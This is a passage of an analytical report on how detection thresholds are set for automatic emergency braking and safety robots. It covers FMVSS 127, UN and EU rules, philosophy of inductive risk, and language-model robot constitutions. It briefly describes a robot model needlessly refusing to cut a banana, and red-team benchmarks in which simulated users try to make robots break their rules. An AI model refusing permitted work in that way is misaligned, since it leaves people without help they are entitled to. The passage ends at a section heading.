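The argument is much weaker for a driverless taxi, because passengers presumably can't turn off its emergency braking. They can choose another taxi, which matters to the company but doesn't leave pedestrians unprotected. The argument is stronger in a factory. If a laser scanner keeps stopping a robot for people who are only walking past, a worker under pressure to meet a production target may block or bypass it. That removes the protection for everyone, including the next person who reaches into the cell. A slightly smaller protective field could therefore be safer if it keeps workers from bypassing the scanner.

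Employers and carmakers can also keep people from disabling a protection without changing the threshold or shrinking the field. An employer can move a walkway away from the robot, and a carmaker can use gentle slowing, the middle option described earlier. The system can also show the driver what it reacted to, which may make a false alarm easier to accept. These measures reduce the annoyance without causing the system to overlook more people.

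The Freightliner and Honda crashes show that false braking can cause serious injuries, so reducing it may save lives even if nobody would have switched the system off.

### Telling a better detector from a higher threshold

Intel's lidar experiment shows that a fall in false alarms can be misleading. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 cut them by 92%, while raising it and adding the obstacle monitor cut them by only 46%. A company that judged the two changes by complaints would choose the first, even though the system then missed 90 objects, compared with four under the second.

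To find out what an update did, a company has to run the old and new software on the same recordings, with people labelled, and publish the misses and false alarms for both. If false alarms fall and misses do not rise, the system has improved. If misses rise, the company may only have raised the threshold, or it may have improved the detector but raised the threshold so far that the car protects people less than before.

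A company can check whether new software detects pedestrians better by comparing it with the old software at the same rate of false stops. In an invented example, the old software misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians and makes 10 false stops per 10,000 km, while the new software misses 25 and makes 2 false stops. The company raises the old software's threshold until it also makes only 2 false stops. If the old software then misses 60 pedestrians, the new software is better. Pedestrians are still slightly worse off after the update, because the company reduced false stops so far that misses rose from 20 to 25.

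Publishing this comparison at every threshold gives the trade-off curve described at the start, known as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A better detector improves the curve, but raising the threshold can't. The recordings also have to pass through the tracking, path prediction and braking software. Otherwise, a longer wait before braking would reduce false stops without showing up in the figures for misses.

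If a robot's true miss rate rises from 2% to 3% between versions, the company needs to test each version on about 3,800 separate encounters with people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same encounters can reduce that number. Complaints about false alarms, by contrast, reach the company without it having to collect or label any data.

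NHTSA has asked for some of the right information about the Freightliner trucks. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler, it defines the alleged defect only as false-positive errors. But it also asks for any requirements Daimler set for the false-positive rate and the ROC curve, the thresholds at each stage of warning and braking, and any comparison with rival systems. If Daimler has measured these curves, including one for OnGuard, NHTSA could tell whether OnGuard's lower rate of claims comes from better detection or from missing more obstacles. The letter also explains how Daimler can request confidentiality for its answers, so the public may never see the curves.

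## What regulators fix and what they leave to manufacturers

Vehicle regulators mostly test what a whole car does when a dummy appears in front of it, and the manufacturer chooses the confidence score at which the car brakes. No American standard sets this threshold, and neither do the UN, EU or British rules, although NHTSA has asked Daimler which thresholds it uses in its trucks.

Regulators have good reasons to test how a machine behaves instead of setting its confidence threshold. Scores aren't comparable between detectors, and American law requires safety standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". Whether a car hit a dummy is also much easier to establish than what a neural network's score means. But such tests restrict the threshold only in the situations they cover.

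### The American braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and other light vehicles. The rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year. Twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to fit AEB voluntarily, and about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had it, but the promise covered only low-speed braking for vehicles ahead. NHTSA also doubted that its consumer ratings would spread pedestrian braking as quickly as they had spread other features, because pedestrian braking protects someone outside the car.

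Under the standard, AEB must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. It must apply the brakes when a collision is "imminent". Manufacturers petitioned for a definition of that word, but NHTSA (2024) replied that it was using the plain meaning. Engineers therefore have to choose the numbers that define "imminent" themselves.

The standard also includes track tests, in which the car must not touch the dummy at all.

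| Pedestrian dummy | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult running across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the road ahead | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

The night tests matter because 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. A car must pass each test on its first attempt, and NHTSA may run as many tests as it likes on the same car.

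Manufacturers may not fit a control whose only purpose is to switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB), although the system may switch itself off in certain situations. This weakens the argument that a higher threshold protects pedestrians by keeping drivers from disabling AEB. If almost nobody can disable it, raising the threshold mainly makes the system miss more pedestrians.

NHTSA points out that the standard doesn't specify when or how hard a car must brake. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 17. The second car can start braking about 0.6 seconds later, which gives its detector roughly six more frames at 10 frames a second. Both cars can meet the standard, although the first has to brake on much weaker evidence.

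### Two false-activation tests

The standard has two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. The car travels at 80 km/h in both, and AEB must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes both tests in a summary of the 2023 proposal, and NHTSA kept them in the final rule.

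Neither test involves a person or anything that looks like one. The plate test mainly checks whether a strong radar reflection triggers the brakes, and the gap test checks whether the car mistakes objects beside its path for objects in it. A car that braked hard for every signpost, or for everyone waiting at the kerb, could pass both.

The limit also allows a car to brake at 2.4 m/s² for three seconds, which would slow it from 80 to 54 km/h. Some of the slowdowns that Tesla owners complained about were gentler than that.

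As alternatives to these two track tests, NHTSA considered having manufacturers document their design process or having cars store data about activations. Stored data could have shown how often cars brake unnecessarily on real roads, which the track tests can't show.

### How much freedom the tests leave

A no-contact test puts an upper limit on the detection threshold, because the dummy has to score above it early enough for the car to stop. A false-activation test puts a lower limit on it, because the harmless object has to score below it.

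As an invented example, suppose a detector's "person" score for the dummy is always at least 0.8 by the time the car must brake, and its score for the steel plate and parked cars is never above 0.05. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.8 would then pass every test. The manufacturer could choose 0.3, which would protect a pedestrian half hidden by a hedge who scores 0.4, or 0.7, at which the car would ignore that pedestrian.

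If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.05 implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.8 implies that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, yet a car using it could meet the standard.

### What the carmakers asked for

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group whose members include GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai, petitioned NHTSA to change the standard, as did some manufacturers on their own. The petitioners asked it to allow contact with the dummy at up to 10 km/h, accept five passes in seven runs, and permit a manual off switch. NHTSA refused all three requests in November 2024.

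The Alliance's best argument was that braking varies from run to run. In NHTSA's tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time left before a collision when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in that time. If it needed its full braking distance and braked 0.15 seconds late, it would hit a stationary dummy at about 19 km/h, assuming braking at 8 m/s². Allowing contact at 10 km/h would not have solved the problem, because it makes up for a delay of only about 0.04 seconds.

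A manufacturer has to make the car brake earlier than most runs require, so that it still brakes in time on the run where it reacts slowest. Unless the detector or the brakes improve, braking earlier means acting on weaker evidence, which adds false alarms. The carmakers are right that the no-contact rule pushes them to do this.

Five passes in seven would have relaxed the standard far more. The table assumes ten different tests and independent runs.

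| Chance of avoiding the dummy in one run | Passes all ten with one run each | Passes all ten with five of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 96% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of passing all ten tests with one run each, a car can hit the dummy in only about one run in 200. If each test instead required five passes in seven runs, the car could hit the dummy in one run in 18 and have the same chance of passing. NHTSA had good reason to refuse the looser rule, because a car meets each real pedestrian once, even though some decent systems will fail a single run by bad luck.

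The two sides also disagreed about whether the fleet could comply. Among the 2023 models that NHTSA tested for braking behind another vehicle, only one avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, though not in every run of the hardest condition. The Alliance argued that one car passing some of the time is weak evidence about the others. NHTSA replied that the law lets it set standards that force technology to improve, and that this car cost less than the market average. It also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models. That is fast progress, but these results are weak evidence of how well cars stop for a pedestrian at night.

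### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. According to a Reuters report published on Boursorama, the group said the standard was practically impossible to meet with available technology, and the case was still pending in late November 2026.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, with small manufacturers still getting an extra year. Its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In the notice, as quoted by Land Line, NHTSA worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles.

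This is still a proposal, despite the headline of the press release. The public has 60 days to comment after the notice appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule that changes it.

NHTSA also wants comments and performance data on whether the requirements are practicable, false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. Its response could affect the detection threshold more than the new date does. If NHTSA allowed some contact with the dummy, manufacturers could wait for stronger evidence before braking. If it instead added a false-activation test with a person-like object, such as a pedestrian dummy that stops at the kerb, manufacturers would need a detector and prediction software that can distinguish this case from one that requires braking.

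John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, welcomed the proposal. He said that without substantial changes, the standard would make cars with AEB unpredictable and erratic to drive, and that manufacturers might stop selling some models. The group also considers it unrealistic to require a car to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer and health organisations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), arguing that the industry already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of driverless vehicles, which need automatic braking too, and it does not want NHTSA to weaken the requirements. The National Consumers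 League (2026) has also criticised the proposal.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a car can have AEB without being able to stop for a pedestrian in the dark. Bozzella's warning is plausible, but to judge it, NHTSA would have to know how many false stops per 10,000 km a car makes now and how many it makes at the highest threshold that passes the tests.

NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives a year appears to mean the lives saved over the lifetime of one year's new vehicles. If so, about 700 more people could die because the delay exempts two more years of vehicles, minus however many manufacturers save by improving their systems anyway. Boursorama also reports NHTSA's earlier estimates of $354 million a year in costs and $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion in net benefits over the vehicles' lifetimes.

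### Emergency braking under UN and EU rules

The EU and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations, which require an authority to approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers AEB in cars and vans, is close to what the American carmakers asked for.

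| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation No. 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with pedestrian dummy | Never | Allowed at reduced speed in the faster tests |
| Top speed in pedestrian tests | 65 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Light in pedestrian tests | Day and night | Day |
| Attempts | One | Two passes in up to three runs |
| Manual off switch | Not allowed | Allowed, if it takes two deliberate actions and resets at the next start |
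| Detection threshold | Manufacturer's choice | Manufacturer's choice |

The UN regulation also limits the total share of failed runs, so a manufacturer can't rely on a third attempt in every test. It requires a design that avoids emergency braking where the driver would not see a collision coming, but it sets no maximum rate of false alarms.

Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists. Its test is easier than the US one, which may not apply until 2031. The EU rule protects people sooner, but its daylight test leaves the miss rate at night almost entirely to the manufacturer. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, detectors with a threshold set in daytime conditions missed far more objects at night than intended.

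### Rules for driverless vehicles

A few track tests can't cover everything a driverless car may meet, so regulators outside the United States also require the manufacturer to argue that its vehicle is safe. This argument, with the evidence for it, is called a safety case.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, was written for roads that pedestrians may not use. Its test of whether a collision was avoidable relies partly on a model of a competent and careful human driver. A UN working group has also drafted a much broader regulation for automated driving, which the UN's vehicle forum scheduled for a vote in June 2026. The draft combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, track and road tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

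The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles and taxis. As adopted in 2022, it let a manufacturer sell up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. It also requires a safety case and gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. If 1,500 vehicles each ran 12 hours a day, that would take more than four years. An authority that approves the vehicle before then has to rely on simulation, shorter tests and the manufacturer's reasoning. The target also does little to constrain the detection threshold, because a vehicle that drives slowly enough could meet it with a poor detector.

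Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet say how strictly officials will apply this standard.

This standard usefully covers behaviour that no threshold controls, such as slowing down near a school before any child is visible. Officials could also use it to penalise needless braking, since careful drivers rarely brake hard for a shadow. But the result depends heavily on whether officials compare averages or individual encounters, because a vehicle could hit fewer people on average than careful drivers do and still hit more wheelchair users.

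The United States has no federal test of how well a driverless car drives. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have submitted to independent assessments of their safety processes and reported data on their vehicles. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. An assessor could have asked how a company had chosen its detection threshold, though AV STEP would not have set one.

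NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should assess driverless vehicles. It expects to identify driving skills that it can check with objective, repeatable tests, along with measures that predict and track safety. Until such tests exist, the agency mostly learns about a driverless car's missed detections from crash reports and defect investigations, after the car is on the road.

### From the test track to the road

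If a car avoids the dummy in ten runs out of ten, we can say with 95% confidence only that it would hit the dummy in fewer than 26% of such runs. A hundred runs without a hit would lower that figure to about 3%. Both figures apply only to runs like those in the test.

Real encounters differ from the tests in ways that affect the confidence score. The dummies represent an upright adult and an upright child, so the tests don't cover people in wheelchairs, lying in the road or bending down. The standard also specifies the weather and the road surface. NHTSA accepts that real conditions vary in ways it can't test efficiently, and says it allows for this when estimating the standard's benefits.

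Suppose 60% of a car's encounters with pedestrians resemble the tests, and the car misses 0.1% of the people in them. The other 40% involve rain, unusual postures or people who are partly hidden, and the car misses 10% of those people. With these invented figures, the overall miss rate is 4.06%. If the manufacturer eliminated every miss in the tested situations, the overall rate would fall only to 4%, and track tests would not show the remaining misses.

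NHTSA cites a 2022 IIHS estimate that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. That is far below the perfect record a car needs on the test track, but it isn't a detection rate, because some people step out too late for any car to stop, and some of the systems didn't work well in the dark.

A manufacturer can tune a car to the tests without meaning to cheat. Its engineers will drive towards the standard dummy many times and adjust the software until the car passes reliably. If they also train the detector on images of that dummy, the dummy's lowest score might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. They could then raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, and the car would still pass. Drivers would complain less about false alarms, but the car would no longer brake for a real pedestrian who scores 0.6.

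Engineers could also use a low threshold only at the speeds the tests cover. Between 65 and 73 km/h, the standard requires pedestrian braking but doesn't test it, and above 73 km/h it doesn't require pedestrian braking. A manufacturer worried about false braking on fast roads could raise the threshold steeply above 65 km/h. People walking along unlit rural roads would then lose protection.

Manufacturers could also cheat deliberately. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, and a manufacturer could presumably train pedestrian-detection software to recognise a test dummy on an empty track.

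Changing the dummy's clothes, posture or surroundings without notice would make this kind of tuning harder, but NHTSA has to state its standards in objective terms. It defended FMVSS 127 against the carmakers partly by pointing out that the standard lists all the test conditions. The agency can still choose any speed within the published ranges and repeat the tests, so a car that passes only at a few speeds is likely to fail.

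## Who should set the threshold, and what they should have to show

Regulators mostly test the whole vehicle, so the manufacturer's engineers choose the detection threshold. Philosophers of science have long debated whether such a choice is technical or moral. In the 1950s they used vaccines and belt buckles as examples, but their arguments apply closely to detectors.

### Can an expert avoid value judgements?

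*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

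A detection threshold is a rule for accepting hypotheses. A robot that drives on past a shape with a score of 0.05 has in effect accepted the hypothesis that nobody is there. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.1% lets the robot accept that hypothesis only when its probability is above 99.9%, while a threshold of 50% requires a probability just above 50%. Rudner also quotes a textbook's admission that the usual significance levels, such as 1% and 5%, became established without any rigid theoretical justification. The same is true of default detection thresholds such as 0.25 and 0.5.

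Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that the expert should report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. An expert who simply accepts or rejects the batch will be wrong for one of them. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everyone would still be wrong for the vet.

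A company that sells one detector to makers of factory arms and makers of motorway lorries has the same problem. On Jeffrey's view, it should supply calibrated probabilities without a threshold, and each customer should choose a threshold for each action. A robot could then slow down at a 0.1% chance of a person and brake at 9%, roughly as in the earlier example with three actions. This is good engineering advice, because later software can't use a box the detector has discarded. But it only passes the decision on to someone else, who has to choose the thresholds in advance because a robot has a fraction of a second to act.

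Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey denied that the expert has to accept even that, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view. The problem is a practical one for detectors. In the fog test by Taylor and colleagues, 17% of the boxes with estimated probabilities near 9% were real objects. An engineer who reports the 9% figure has decided that the calibration images were good enough, and how good they need to be depends on the harm a wrong figure could cause.

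In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they have to communicate their results. The form matters for robots too, since the factory detector described at the start can report only "a person is detected" or "no person is present" and can't pass on a probability of 35%. Whoever specified those two outputs left the value judgement to the detector's builder.

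### Value judgements before the threshold

Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value judgements enter research much earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides at least three times, with different results. In 1990, a group of seven could not agree on how to classify some of the growths and decided by majority vote.

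A pathologist in a dioxin study who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but may make dioxin look safer than it is, which can weaken regulation. Classifying them all as cancer may cause industry needless expense. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee these consequences must weigh them.

Annotators who label images for detectors must also decide whether to count a doubtful shape, such as a possible leg behind a parked van, as a person. If they skip doubtful cases, the detector can learn to give such shapes low scores, and the test won't count the resulting misses. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 clearly visible people and 100 doubtful ones, and the detector misses 20 of the first group and 60 of the second. Its miss rate is 2% if the annotators skip the doubtful people and 7.3% if they label them. A regulator with a 3% limit would approve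 the software only if the annotators had skipped them.

Douglas's other two stages also have counterparts in robot detection. A company that tests whether an update has raised the miss rate has to choose a significance level, and a stricter level lets more harmful updates pass as harmless. A team that has no images of snow has to assume something about how the detector performs in it. Toxicologists were in a similar position when they disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose, which the experiments were too small to settle.

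People who later read the results usually can't see these early choices, so Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the developer discloses how it labelled, tested and calibrated the detector. Engineers can't avoid value judgements, but this doesn't entitle them to make those judgements alone. It is a reason to write them down so that other people can object.

### Robots that follow written rules

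In robots controlled by language models, the threshold is even harder to find. Google DeepMind's AutoRT (2024) was an early example. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described a robot's camera images. A language model then proposed tasks and checked them against a "robot constitution", a list of rules written by the developers. One rule barred tasks involving humans, animals or other living things. If the description left out a person, nothing in it showed the language model that this rule applied.

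In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared 339 constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, including Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and long lists of rules that a model had generated from images. Given a situation and an instruction, such as to crush rubbish with a gripper while a young child watches from close by, the model had to say whether the instruction violated the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues then compared its answers with people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable.

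With the best constitution, which was about 300,000 characters long, the model agreed with people in 87.7% of cases, compared with 85.1% for Asimov's laws and 83.6% with no constitution. The constitution made much more difference when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution. Agreement was then 80.9% with the best constitution and 33.6% without one, although the model without a constitution also had to answer a slightly different question.

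Agreement weights a needless refusal and a missed danger equally, which implies a cost ratio λ of 1. A constitution that prevented two needless refusals but caused one missed danger would therefore score higher. In a live demonstration, the model needlessly refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile.

A follow-up benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models recognise physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios about 92% of the time. On video, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1. When the models had to respect a robot's physical limits, such as the most weight it could lift, they pointed to an unsuitable object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer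 models may do better.

Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human raters' by 0.75 seconds on average. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 metres in that time.

Neither benchmark scores a model on what it does when it is unsure whether a person is there. The situations in ASIMOV generally state or show who is present, and ASIMOV-2.0 asks about the risk to "the human subject in the video". Jindal and colleagues also removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed too much. This makes the scoring fairer but removes the kind of doubtful case where a threshold matters most.

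Research from 2026 has mostly not addressed this gap. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) applies conditional rules, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife", to a symbolic description of the robot's surroundings. A person missing from the description triggers no rule. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, the mainstream benchmarks simulate malicious users who try to make the robot break its rules. They test whether a robot refuses an order to hit someone, which is a different skill from noticing that someone is there.

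*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) proposes that a robot keep track of the evidence for any fact on which safety depends, and look again when its uncertainty could change which action is safe. Suppose a robot has to stop when there is at least a 1% chance that a shape is a person. It needs another look if it puts the chance between 0.2% and 5%, because that range includes the threshold, but it can stop without one if it puts the chance between 20% and 40%.

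### Where the threshold lies when a model answers in words

To answer a question, a language model gives each possible next word a probability. Asked whether an instruction violates the constitution, it might give "True" 30% and "False" 70%. If it always outputs the more likely of the two, it answers "False", and its threshold is 50%. If it instead picks at random according to the probabilities, the robot will sometimes refuse and sometimes obey in the same situation.

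Sermanet and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate a "violation score", which was 0% for cutting a banana with a knife and 92% for using the knife on a hand. A developer could therefore make the robot refuse at a score of 1% instead of 50%, provided that scores that low are calibrated.

The violation score combines different kinds of doubt. A score of 10% could mean a 10% chance that the object under a cloth is a hand. It could also mean that the hand is in plain view but the model assigns only a 10% chance that a light touch counts as harm. In the first case the robot should look again, and in the second someone should clarify the rule.

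The wording of a request can also change the threshold. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites a benchmark in which rephrasing the same request changed an agent's rate of action by tens of percentage points. A developer who rewrites a prompt to make it clearer could therefore weaken a protective rule without noticing.

A developer could try to write the threshold into the rule, for example "treat anything with at least a 1% chance of being a person as a person". This works only if the model can estimate the chance accurately and acts on the stated threshold. Derner cites three studies in which researchers told language models how serious each error would be. In one, the models' tendency to abstain hardly changed. In another, it moved in the right direction but stayed far from the best level. In the third, the information mainly influenced models that reason before they answer.

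In CATWAY, Derner instead keeps the costs out of the prompt. A language model's answers yield probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Ordinary software then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, using a table that the robot's operator can change.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
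| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is unsafe with probability p and otherwise clear. The expected loss is 20p for executing it, (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p for asking, and 4(1 − p) for refusing. The robot therefore executes the instruction if p is below 1/19 (about 5%), refuses if p is above 60%, and asks in between. If the operator raises the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100, the robot executes only if p is below about 1%.

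Derner tested the method with three small language models. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods, one of which stated the penalties in the prompt. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, although by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. In two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, its penalty was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons but never significantly higher.

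CATWAY asks the model the same question ten times and counts the answers, but ten answers are too few to measure a small probability. If a model answers "unsafe" 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that none of its ten answers will be "unsafe". With two of the six model configurations, a version that used only this vote never executed a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote did not produce enough confidence. Derner therefore combined the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

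In CATWAY's tests, the text given to the model states which people are present, so this method doesn't yet deal with a doubtful detection either. It could if the text said "possible person, 8%" instead of either listing the person or leaving her out. But CATWAY needs eleven model outputs for each decision. That may be fast enough before a robot starts a task, but probably not when someone steps in front of a moving arm, so a laser scanner or similar sensor would still have to stop the arm.

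### Five candidates for the decision

The developer knows the detector best. The raw threshold that gives a given miss rate can change with every training run, so only someone with the current version can find it. But the developer loses customers over false alarms and rarely hears about misses. Even a developer that knew of every miss could have the wrong incentive. Suppose it pays the full cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the cost of injuring a pedestrian, because she and her insurer bear the rest. It then saves money by using a tenth of the right λ. If the right λ is 1,000, this raises the threshold from about 0.1% to about 1%.

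The owner or user could set the threshold, since they know where the robot works. Sermanet and colleagues mention that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to keep working near people. The main objection, as with drivers who adjust a car's sensitivity, is that the risk falls on other people. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* argues that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a warning label can all reach a robot as language but should not have the same authority. A guest who tells the robot not to mind him shouldn't be able to weaken the protection of a toddler in the same room.

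Manufacturers could let owners make a robot more cautious than it was on delivery, but never less cautious. This suits a factory arm better than a car, because a car that stops needlessly endangers the people behind it.

Standards committees already make decisions of this kind. ISO 13855 assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, and that assumption determines how well a factory robot protects someone who runs towards it. A committee can pool the experience of many companies and define tests that let buyers compare detectors. But companies that must comply with a standard often supply many of the experts who write it, and the people a robot might hit rarely take part. Revising a standard can also take longer than a detector stays in use.

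A regulator can hold every manufacturer to the same limit, so that none loses customers to a less cautious competitor. It can demand confidential data, and it answers to an elected government. It can't sensibly prescribe a raw score, but it could set a maximum miss rate or a minimum λ. The main objection is that it gets much of its evidence from manufacturers, who also lobby and sue it. The proposal to delay the American braking standard shows how long even a simple track test can take to come into force.

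The people exposed to the risk have the strongest moral claim to a say in the threshold, because they could be injured and most of them never agreed to the risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by others. He doesn't treat this right as absolute, because almost everything people do creates some risk for someone. It can be overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He also rejects the common practice of simply adding up everyone's risks and benefits.

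Pedestrians could gain from driverless cars if the cars hit fewer people than human drivers do. But Hansson holds that the arrangement has to benefit each person exposed to it. Detectors miss children more often than adults, so a threshold could make the roads safer for adults but more dangerous for children. The children would then have a justified complaint even if total deaths fell.

The main objection to leaving the decision to the people exposed is that nobody can ask everyone who might cross a road, and if each of them had a veto, there would be no cars. The people exposed also face different risks. A motorcyclist who rides behind driverless cars has reason to want fewer false stops. A panel of residents could still choose between operating points described in everyday terms. It might consider, for example, whether the city should accept 50 more false stops a day to protect one more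 pedestrian a year. A panel that said yes would accept a λ of at least about 18,000.

It is probably best to divide the decision. A regulator could set the maximum miss rate after consulting the people exposed to the risk, and a standards committee could define who counts as missed and how to test for it. The developer would then find the threshold that meets the limit for each version of its software, and owners could choose a more cautious setting where this doesn't endanger others. The regulator would still rely on the developer's measurements, so the developer should have to publish enough for outsiders to check them.

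### What a justification should contain

The table shows what a developer might publish for a factory arm. All the figures are invented.

| The developer states | Example |
|---|---|
| The value judgement | The arm may fail to stop in time for at most 1 in 1,000 workers who approach it |
| Who counts | Anyone partly visible to the camera, including people who are kneeling |
| How it tested the arm | 4,800 separate approaches, about 100 per shift |
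| Result at a threshold of 0.3 | 9 workers missed, 1 false stop per shift |
| Result at a threshold of 0.1 (chosen) | 1 worker missed, 6 false stops per shift |
| Result at a threshold of 0.05 | 1 worker missed, 20 false stops per shift |
| Results by group | 400 of the approaches were by kneeling workers, with none missed at 0.1 |
| What counts as a miss | The arm is still moving when the worker reaches it |
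| Rule for updates | Test the old and new versions on the same approaches and publish misses and false stops for both |

A reader can use these figures to check the choice. One miss in 4,800 approaches is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. The approaches cover about 48 shifts, so lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 caused 240 more false stops and avoided 8 misses, or 30 for each miss avoided. Few people would object to that if a miss could crush someone's hand. Lowering the threshold further to 0.05 would have added 672 false stops without avoiding any more misses in the test.

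With no misses in 400 approaches, the developer can claim only that the arm misses fewer than about 1 in 130 kneeling workers. To show that the arm meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 for them as well, the developer would have to test about 2,600 more such approaches without a miss. Until then, the factory should keep people from kneeling near the arm or protect them in some other way. The developer should report results for poor light, dust and other conditions in the same way.

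The definition of a miss covers the whole chain from the camera to the brake, so an added delay before braking would show up in the published figures.

The rule for updates has to cover the labels as well as the software. If annotators stop labelling people who are mostly hidden, the miss rate falls even though the robot protects people no better than before. The developer should therefore compare versions using the same labels, and explain any changes to the labels.

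### What safety standards already demand

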